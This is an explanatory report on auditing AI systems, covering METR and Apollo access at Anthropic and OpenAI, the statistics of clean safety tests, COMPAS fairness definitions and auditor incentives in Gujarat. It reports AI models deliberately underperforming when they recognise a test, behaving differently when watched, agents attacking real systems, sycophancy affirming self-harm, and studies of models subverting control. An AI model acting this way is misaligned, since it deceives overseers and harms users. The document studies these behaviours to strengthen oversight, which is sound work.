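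Black-box testing by arrangement with the company can help to answer that. The auditor still sees only inputs and outputs, but Marlow can supply a version without safeguards, even before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving such versions to outside specialists in biosafety and cyber security. OpenAI also let several organisations read a model's written reasoning, which can show that the model is deliberately doing badly because it has recognised that it is being tested.

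A model might also hold back without writing this down. To find out whether a low score reflects a real lack of ability, an auditor needs access to the model's internals, either to examine its calculations as it answers or to train it a little further and see whether the missing ability appears. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues made the first full case for such access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They added that auditors with this access can mount stronger attacks on a model's safeguards than auditors who can only try different prompts.

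This access is of limited use to an auditor without enough computing power. When OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them, it asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure to do that.

None of this would show whether Marlow had run the biology test five times and reported the lowest score. The auditor needs the company's records to check that. Casper's group called access to such records "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

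Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research and development. The Californian nonprofit METR (2026), which tests advanced models, reviewed the argument using non-public material and found that it relied on an internal survey that was too small and too crudely worded to support it. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It could not have found the faults in the survey by testing the model alone.

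Records still mostly describe what a company intended to do. To learn whether Marlow's staff are using a stronger model internally without the monitoring promised in its documents, an auditor has to talk to them and see the systems they use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is testing models, and it was then trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the example is good.

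Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an outside group, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### What the assurance levels would require

At level 1 of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, the auditor might confirm the score of 54% but take Marlow's word that the tested model is the one on sale.

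At level 2 the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company. The auditor might compare the test logs with the release records and ask staff how they chose the 60% threshold. At level 3 the auditor would assume even less. The auditor could rule out that Marlow had submitted a deliberately weakened copy of the model only at level 4.

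In January, the group placed the best existing practice at level 1. METR's recent work at Anthropic looks closer to level 2, because METR used internal data and interviews to examine the company as a whole. But it examined only one kind of risk. A full audit under the group's proposal would also cover deliberate misuse, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

A company can change its models within days of an audit, so the group also wants each report to state the assumptions its conclusions depend on, and the conclusions to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

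### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives the six team members equipment and a place to work. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, on terms that give them less access and less freedom to publish.

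METR's first large report on this work appeared on 5 November. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the change was due to AI doing some of the research. This matters for safety because if a company's models help to build better models, they could improve faster than the company's precautions.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

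METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

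These ranges are wide even with METR's access, but that access let METR examine explanations that an outsider could only speculate about. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The "employee-like" access was still incomplete, since Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

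The redactions are a bigger problem for readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list important evidence it could and could not discuss.

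METR published a second finding the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public version of Anthropic's report differed from the private one; METR had read both. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate at just under a twofold speedup and said this was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Only someone with both versions could have noticed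 that the public statement, though defensible, made Anthropic sound further from a doubling, and more certain of that, than it was.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Their access is considerably narrower than his promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

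| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI speeds up its research | Its own reports; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a test of its monitoring may follow | Its own findings, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
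| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's internal tests would catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Results on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Some lessons; its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

The researchers can investigate important questions under these terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether training rewards models for subverting control, and whether models have tried to do so during internal use. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, according to a description by OpenAI quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

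Auditors' access is weakest when it comes to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

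Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo could still use an employee's warning to decide what to investigate. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about internal-only models. The main argument for embedding assessors was that dangerous behaviour can begin long before release, so the public won't see results for the models where embedding matters most. Transluce can, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

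These terms are still better than the ones OpenAI offered a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI's sample contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI can now ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo's and Transluce's pilots have fixed lengths, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. During the pilot, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board committee, and will publish what it asked for and what it was refused. Both AI companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors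 or evaluators. But they choose whom they work with and on what terms, and either could decline to renew an arrangement it found uncomfortable.

### What the companies want assessors for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists three functions for which its members use outside assessors. Each function needs different access.

The first is confirmation, in which the assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun a test, review its design, or check the whole argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. To rerun a test, the assessor needs almost the same version of the model and full records of the original test, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. To review the argument, the assessor needs the documents, but the Forum concedes that these show how a company designed its safeguards,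 not how they work in practice. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were mainly of this kind, as is Transluce's study of OpenAI's tests.

The Forum uses "robustness" to mean testing the same safety claim with the assessor's own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Much of Apollo's work at OpenAI is of this kind. Such testing can uncover faults that a review of the developer's methods would miss, since the developer may have been asking the wrong question.

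In supplementation, the assessor lends the developer expertise or extra staff. Goodfire's work seems closest to this, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. Such work may improve safety more than another report would, but it isn't an audit in itself, and it gives outsiders little new reason to trust the company.

The Forum wants developers to call in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful evidence, and insists that outside assessments can't replace internal ones. Both points are sensible testing practice, but they leave the developer to decide when outside scrutiny is useful, and a developer with something to hide will judge that differently from the public.

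### Why companies hold back

Security is a real concern. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to public models from METR and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. Outside testing can also harm bystanders. OpenAI has described a third-party cyber security test in which a configuration error connected its models to the public internet. One model attacked a real website because the site's address happened to match that of the test's fictional target.

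Redactions made to protect trade secrets are harder to assess. Anthropic's protect its commercial interests and may also serve safety, because publishing a faster way to build powerful models would help every competitor speed up. However, a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and readers of the report couldn't tell the difference.

METR needed 11 weeks to study one question at one company. The Forum warns that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few organisations can do the work well.

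Most proposed remedies deal with who sees the evidence and where. The assessors at both companies work on site and on company equipment, which reduces the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, under strict confidentiality agreements, or having AI systems analyse it and report a summary. They would also send unredacted reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators. Regulators would be a better check than boards, which may share the company's reasons for keeping quiet.

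A company can also let assessors disclose what it has withheld. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have this right in some form, and Transluce will document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Casper's group recommended in 2024 that auditors disclose their access and methods, because a clean result means little if readers don't know what the auditor could see. Practice has improved since 2026, when Brundage and colleagues complained that the public could rarely see the terms of such contracts.

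Readers who are told that evidence is missing still can't judge it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a serious loss while the science is so young. Financial auditors can examine private accounts because accountants broadly agree on how to read them. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about it that an auditor could verify. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be interpreted in several ways, and other researchers can't offer a second opinion on evidence they haven't seen.

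## What can an audit establish, and what can it not?

An auditor can usually establish what a company has written down, what its staff did and how a system behaved in particular tests. The auditor can only predict whether the system will be safe or fair for the people it affects next year, and that prediction depends on assumptions the audit can't fully check.

### From paperwork to prediction

An auditor might reach any of four conclusions about the CV-sifting system, listed here from weakest to strongest.

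| Conclusion | Example | What the next conclusion also requires |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | The vendor has a written policy of testing every version for bias | Staff follow the policy |
| Staff followed a procedure | They tested the current version and a manager approved the result | The test measures something that matters, on suitable data, and the result is good |
| The system had a measured property in these tests | On 6,000 past applications, the women's selection rate was 0.92 of the men's | Future applicants, the employers' settings and the system itself stay close to those in the test, and people agree on what "fair" means |
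| The system will be fair in use | Women who apply next year will get fair treatment | |

Auditors can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by comparing the policy with the test records and repeating the test on their own data. But they cannot test on next year's applications, so relying on the results for future use always involves some trust.

People can easily mistake a weaker conclusion for a stronger one. Marlow AI, the invented developer, passed its compliance audit even though its test was a poor guide to what customers could do with the model.

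Evidence about a vendor's testing procedures still helps with predictions, because a vendor that tests every version of a system properly has a fair chance of catching the next fault. A good result on one version is only weak evidence of how the next will perform.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 3,000 medical questions and finds no dangerous answers. The chatbot may never give one, or it may give them too rarely for any to appear in the test.

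If the chance of a dangerous answer is p, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the auditor sets this chance at 5%:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3

If an auditor runs 3,000 tests and finds no dangerous answers, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 1,000. If people ask the chatbot a million questions a day, that result is compatible with up to 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number could be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one dangerous answer a day, the auditor would need 3 million tests with no dangerous answers.

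Statisticians have known this "rule of three" since at least 1983. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. The table gives Kaur's figures for how often a faulty system would produce a clean result by luck.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | Tests needed to cut the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
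| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined contains 2,100. Tests of this size usually detect a fault that appears once in 100 answers but miss one that appears once in 10,000, which would be far too often for the worst harms.

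The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of one request, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. If the 3,000 medical questions came in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the standard correction that Kaur describes would make them worth only about 880 independent questions. The bound would then rise to roughly 3,400 dangerous answers a day.

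Language models can also give different answers to the same question. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model tested sometimes failed when researchers repeated the same prompts, so asking each question once underestimates the risk. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. The researchers had selected questions that some model had already got wrong, so models are probably more reliable on ordinary questions.

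A skilled attack can provide as much evidence about a model's safety as thousands of routine test questions. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the campaign fails, the model is much more likely to be acceptably safe. A routine test would need about 4,400 answers in a row without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate was 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

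To interpret a failed attack, an auditor has to know how often the attack would succeed against an unsafe model, which means trying it on a model known to have the fault being tested for. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether an attack failed because the model was safe or because the attacker was weak.

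### Why tests are seldom representative

The rule of three works only if the test questions resemble the questions people will ask. Auditors can rarely arrange this, because there are no real users to sample before release, and people keep finding new uses afterwards. Attackers are even harder to represent, because they keep changing their requests until one works.

Kaur compared two common sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 questions that people had put to real chatbots. The test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. The sets may still be useful for studying deliberate misuse, since real attacks may look more like the test requests than ordinary questions do. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to test this against.

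Measured safety also depends on the test's response format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that it can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, so a model that does well on multiple-choice questions may do worse when it writes its own answers. A developer could report whichever result looked better without falsifying anything.

Some faults hardly show up in standard tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes a study in which researchers retrained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed a related fault that reached the public in April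 2025. Its GPT-4o model had become excessively sycophantic and affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test or infer who is asking. Researchers quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* do not yet know how to solve this problem.

### Do the tests measure the right thing?

Even a large and representative test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in nearly all of them, for example in how they defined the ability they were meant to measure. According to the summary of this review in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% relied at least partly on examples chosen for convenience.

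Safety benchmarks have similar problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 of them and found that 81% tested only for risks researchers already knew about, and 79% relied mainly on pass rates or similar proportions. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, so on the others a mildly rude reply could count as much as instructions for a weapon.

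A model with a higher safety score may not be safer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general ability. If an auditor reports that a new model scores higher than the old one, part of the improvement may just come from the new model's greater ability to interpret the questions.

These reviews mostly cover published research, and auditors may have better private tests. But outsiders can't assess a private test unless the auditor explains how it works, and publishing the questions would let developers train their models on them. An auditor can partly address both problems by publishing the method and a sample of the questions while keeping the rest secret.

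### Fair by which definition?

An auditor who wants to call a system "free of bias" must first choose a definition of bias. The best-known dispute over this choice concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Predictions of reoffending were right about equally often for white defendants (59%) and black defendants (63%), but the errors differed by race. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher-risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were about twice as likely as black ones to have been rated lower-risk. ProPublica, the news organisation that published the analysis,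 concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a high score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race, because similar shares of high-scoring black and white defendants went on to reoffend.

Both sides had their numbers broadly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with equal precision for both can't also have equal error rates. The proof uses an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

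**False-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)**

- The *base rate* is the share of the group who reoffend.
- *Precision* is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- The *miss rate* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk.

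Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,200 people, but 50% of group A reoffend, compared with 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| Rated high-risk, and reoffend | 420 | 252 |
| Rated high-risk, but do not reoffend | 280 | 168 |
| Precision | 420 ÷ 700 = 60% | 252 ÷ 420 = 60% |
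| Miss rate | 180 ÷ 600 = 30% | 108 ÷ 360 = 30% |
| False-positive rate | 280 ÷ 600 = 47% | 168 ÷ 840 = 20% |

The tool wrongly rates 47% of group A's non-reoffenders as high-risk, compared with 20% of group B's. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the tool has no information about group membership. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool rates more of its members as high-risk. The same share of high-risk ratings is correct in both groups, so group A also has more wrong ones, among fewer non-reoffenders.

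The designer could cut group A's false-positive rate to 20% and keep its precision at 60%, but only by missing 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never wrongly rates anyone high-risk.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a tool with equal precision for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but the error had little effect on the disputed false-positive and miss rates. More seriously, the data record arrests rather than offences. If the police arrest one group more readily, its recorded reoffending rate will be higher even if the groups behave alike.

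An auditor can't use arithmetic to decide which measure should count. Chouldechova points out that unequal false-positive rates are harmful when a high score leads to a stricter penalty, because a larger share of the people in one group who would not have reoffended receive that penalty. But some American programmes use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and a false positive may then benefit the person. An auditor who examined only the software would get the same numbers in both cases.

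Verma and colleagues write that ProPublica's audit "revealed systemic racial bias" in COMPAS. That is accurate under ProPublica's definition of fairness, but an equally accurate audit using Northpointe's definition could find no bias. The impact ratio in New York's hiring law uses a third definition, equal selection rates. An auditor should therefore name the measure used, report the others where the data allow it, and leave the choice between them to whoever has the authority to make it.

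### What happens after the audit

An audit describes a system at one point in time, but the vendor of the CV-sifting system might replace its underlying language model a month later. Even if the software stays the same, an employer might raise the cut-off score, use the system for a different kind of job, or start receiving applications written by AI. Any of these changes could alter who gets an interview.

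The people who use a system also affect its results. If recruiters look only at the top ten names, a small difference in scores can decide who gets the job, whereas recruiters who read every application may correct the system's mistakes or add their own. Similarly, the Singapore Consensus notes that the danger from a worrying test result on an advanced model depends partly on whether the developer acts on it quickly or plays it down. It adds that audits of how organisations manage safety are still uncommon.

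An auditor can examine these matters by watching recruiters at work or tracing a past incident through a company's records. This takes longer than running a test, and the result is harder to quantify. It may still be the better use of time when the software is sound but people use it poorly.

### Catastrophic risks

Auditors of catastrophic risk have few agreed tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement even on which risks matter most and how they might arise. Aviation and nuclear power have numerical limits on acceptable risk, but AI developers' safety frameworks typically don't, according to the International AI Safety Report. Without such a limit, two auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether a model is safe enough.

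Auditors cannot test directly for a catastrophe. They can test for factors that could contribute to one, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. They must then argue how likely those factors are to lead to a catastrophe, and most of the uncertainty is in that argument.

A test also finds only the worst behaviour that the testers managed to produce, and the model may be capable of worse. The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability. In 2025, several developers added safeguards as a precaution when they could not show that their new models lacked certain dangerous abilities. That is a sensible response to an inconclusive test, though safety then depends on whether the safeguards work.

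### What audits are good at

These limits apply mainly when an audit finds no fault. A single reproducible failure proves that a system can fail, even if the test was unrepresentative. The Singapore Consensus describes a large competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use. Developers can repair the faults that are found, but that doesn't show that none are left.

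Auditors can also check specific claims. If a vendor states that it tested the current version on 6,000 applications and that no group's selection rate fell below 90% of the highest group's rate, an auditor with the records can find out whether this is true without needing a theory of fairness or a forecast.

Audits can also show that evidence is missing. METR, for example, found that an internal survey was too weak to support Anthropic's argument about its own model. Much simpler evidence can be missing too. In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. Readers need both numbers to apply the rule of three, and the companies presumably have them.

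Kaur also argues that critics are wrong to dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. If a model gave harmful answers 1% of the time, 520 tests in a row without one would be very unlikely, so that result is good evidence against a fault that common. Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company, and may have an interest in defending testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The main doubt about common faults is whether the test resembles real use, while a test for very rare faults would usually be too small even if it were perfectly representative.

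### Narrower claims and expiry dates

An auditor can avoid much of this trouble by making narrower claims. The auditor of a CV-sifting system might report that version 4.2, with a cut-off score of 70, selected women at 0.92 times the rate for men among 6,000 applications for office jobs in 2026, and that there were too few data to assess disabled applicants. Nobody could support a general claim that the system is fair. The specific finding is less useful for advertising, but a buyer can tell whether it applies to them. An employer hiring warehouse workers would know to ask for another test.

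The conclusion should also have an expiry date. A fixed date is simple to enforce, and New York's law requires employers to renew their audits every year. But a year is too long for a model that changes every month, and perhaps shorter than necessary for one that hasn't changed. The auditor can also list events that end the conclusion early, such as a new underlying model, a different cut-off or use for a new type of job. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for the most advanced models. The company is usually the first to know about such an event, but it has a reason not to report it because it would have to pay for a new audit.

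In a continuous audit, the auditor, or software that the auditor controls, keeps checking the system while people use it, by calculating selection rates every week or repeating a set of tests after each update. This largely solves the problem of representativeness, because the data come from real use. The samples are also much larger, since a chatbot that answers a million questions a day produces more data in an hour than most benchmarks do.

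Continuous audit can count failures only if someone or something recognises them. A selection rate is easy to calculate from records, but a competent person or program has to read a medical answer to tell whether it is dangerous. If the checker misses half of the dangerous answers, the apparent failure rate will be half the true one. Continuous audit also detects harm only after it has begun. It is therefore suitable for gradual bias in hiring, but it cannot replace tests before release when a single failure could be catastrophic. An auditor who spends years monitoring one client's system may also find it harder to stay independent.

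### An early trial of repeated assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have tried out an assessment process that outsiders could repeat throughout a system's life. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, they describe four tools: a table of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions, a grid for grading the organisation's practices, and a report template. The assessor grades both the organisation's process and its results at each stage, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring. Each grade comes with advice on how to reach the next one, and the assessor can check on a later visit whether the organisation followed that advice.

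The lowest of the four overall grades means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system. This is useful because a company that withholds its records gets a bad grade instead of no grade.

The researchers tried the process on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, which had abandoned it before deployment after a poor reception in testing. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the project partly to show that the company was doing something with AI. The developers had not properly consulted the staff who were meant to use the tool, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". An assessment at the planning stage might have saved the company the cost of building it.

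The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still being tested. One of the seven people interviewed, a member of staff, wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and some knowledge of earlier decisions was lost when people left. This is another reason to assess systems repeatedly, since an auditor who arrives only at the end may find nobody who remembers why the developers made a particular choice.

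The researchers also interviewed six specialists in assurance, auditing or governance, who mostly thought the process was clear and comprehensive. One found it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some warned that different assessors might reach different judgements, and that the resulting errors could be serious.

The trials suggest that interviews can find organisational problems, but they did not test the whole process. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they could not check what people told them or measure how well either system worked. They also did not interview anyone who had applied for housing. The specialists, whom the researchers found through professional contacts, had seen only a ten-minute presentation. Part of the funding came from PwC, an accounting firm that could profit from a market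 in AI assurance. Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory, and say that showing whether the process improves AI systems would take a long-term study comparing teams that use it with teams that don't.

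## Who pays the auditors, and who checks them?

Even a sound test is of little use if the auditor has a reason to report what the client wants to hear. Under most of the laws and agreements described so far, the company under audit chooses its auditor and usually pays the fee. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from factories in India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution as legal when it wasn't, but they did this much less often under a different arrangement.

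### Shopping for an auditor

Suppose the CV-sifting vendor asks two firms for a quote. One asks for a year of applications and proposes to examine race, age and disability as well as sex. The other offers to compare men and women applying for graduate jobs, at half the price. The vendor hires the second firm, which does the arithmetic correctly. The vendor then advertises its system as "independently audited for bias". Nobody has lied, but the first firm has learned that it loses business by proposing thorough audits.

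Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to suggest safety or fairness that it does not show. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a German Marshall Fund paper by Goodman and Trehu, gives the example of HireVue, which marketed its hiring software as having passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In another case, Google submitted an outside assessment of its privacy programme that suggested perfect compliance, although court rulings in the same period suggested that the company had broken federal wiretapping law.

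A good reputation gives an auditor some reason to resist pressure from the clients who pay it, but not always enough. One study of credit ratings compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Removing the fee doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, because an evaluator that hopes to be given access again has a reason to be lenient. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's permission to return. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, can't deal with this conflict.

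Some organisations depend less on their relationships with developers. A member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, comments in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence. However, an organisation that can manage without access may also see less of developers' work.

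### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state's regulator. They had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for false reports.

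But the plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees ($800), so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the regulator. The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly assigned about half of them to the new system.

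| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) in the first year |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which re-measure a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

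Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the existing system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found 59% of plants over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

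The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where they did not have to please a client. This makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms.

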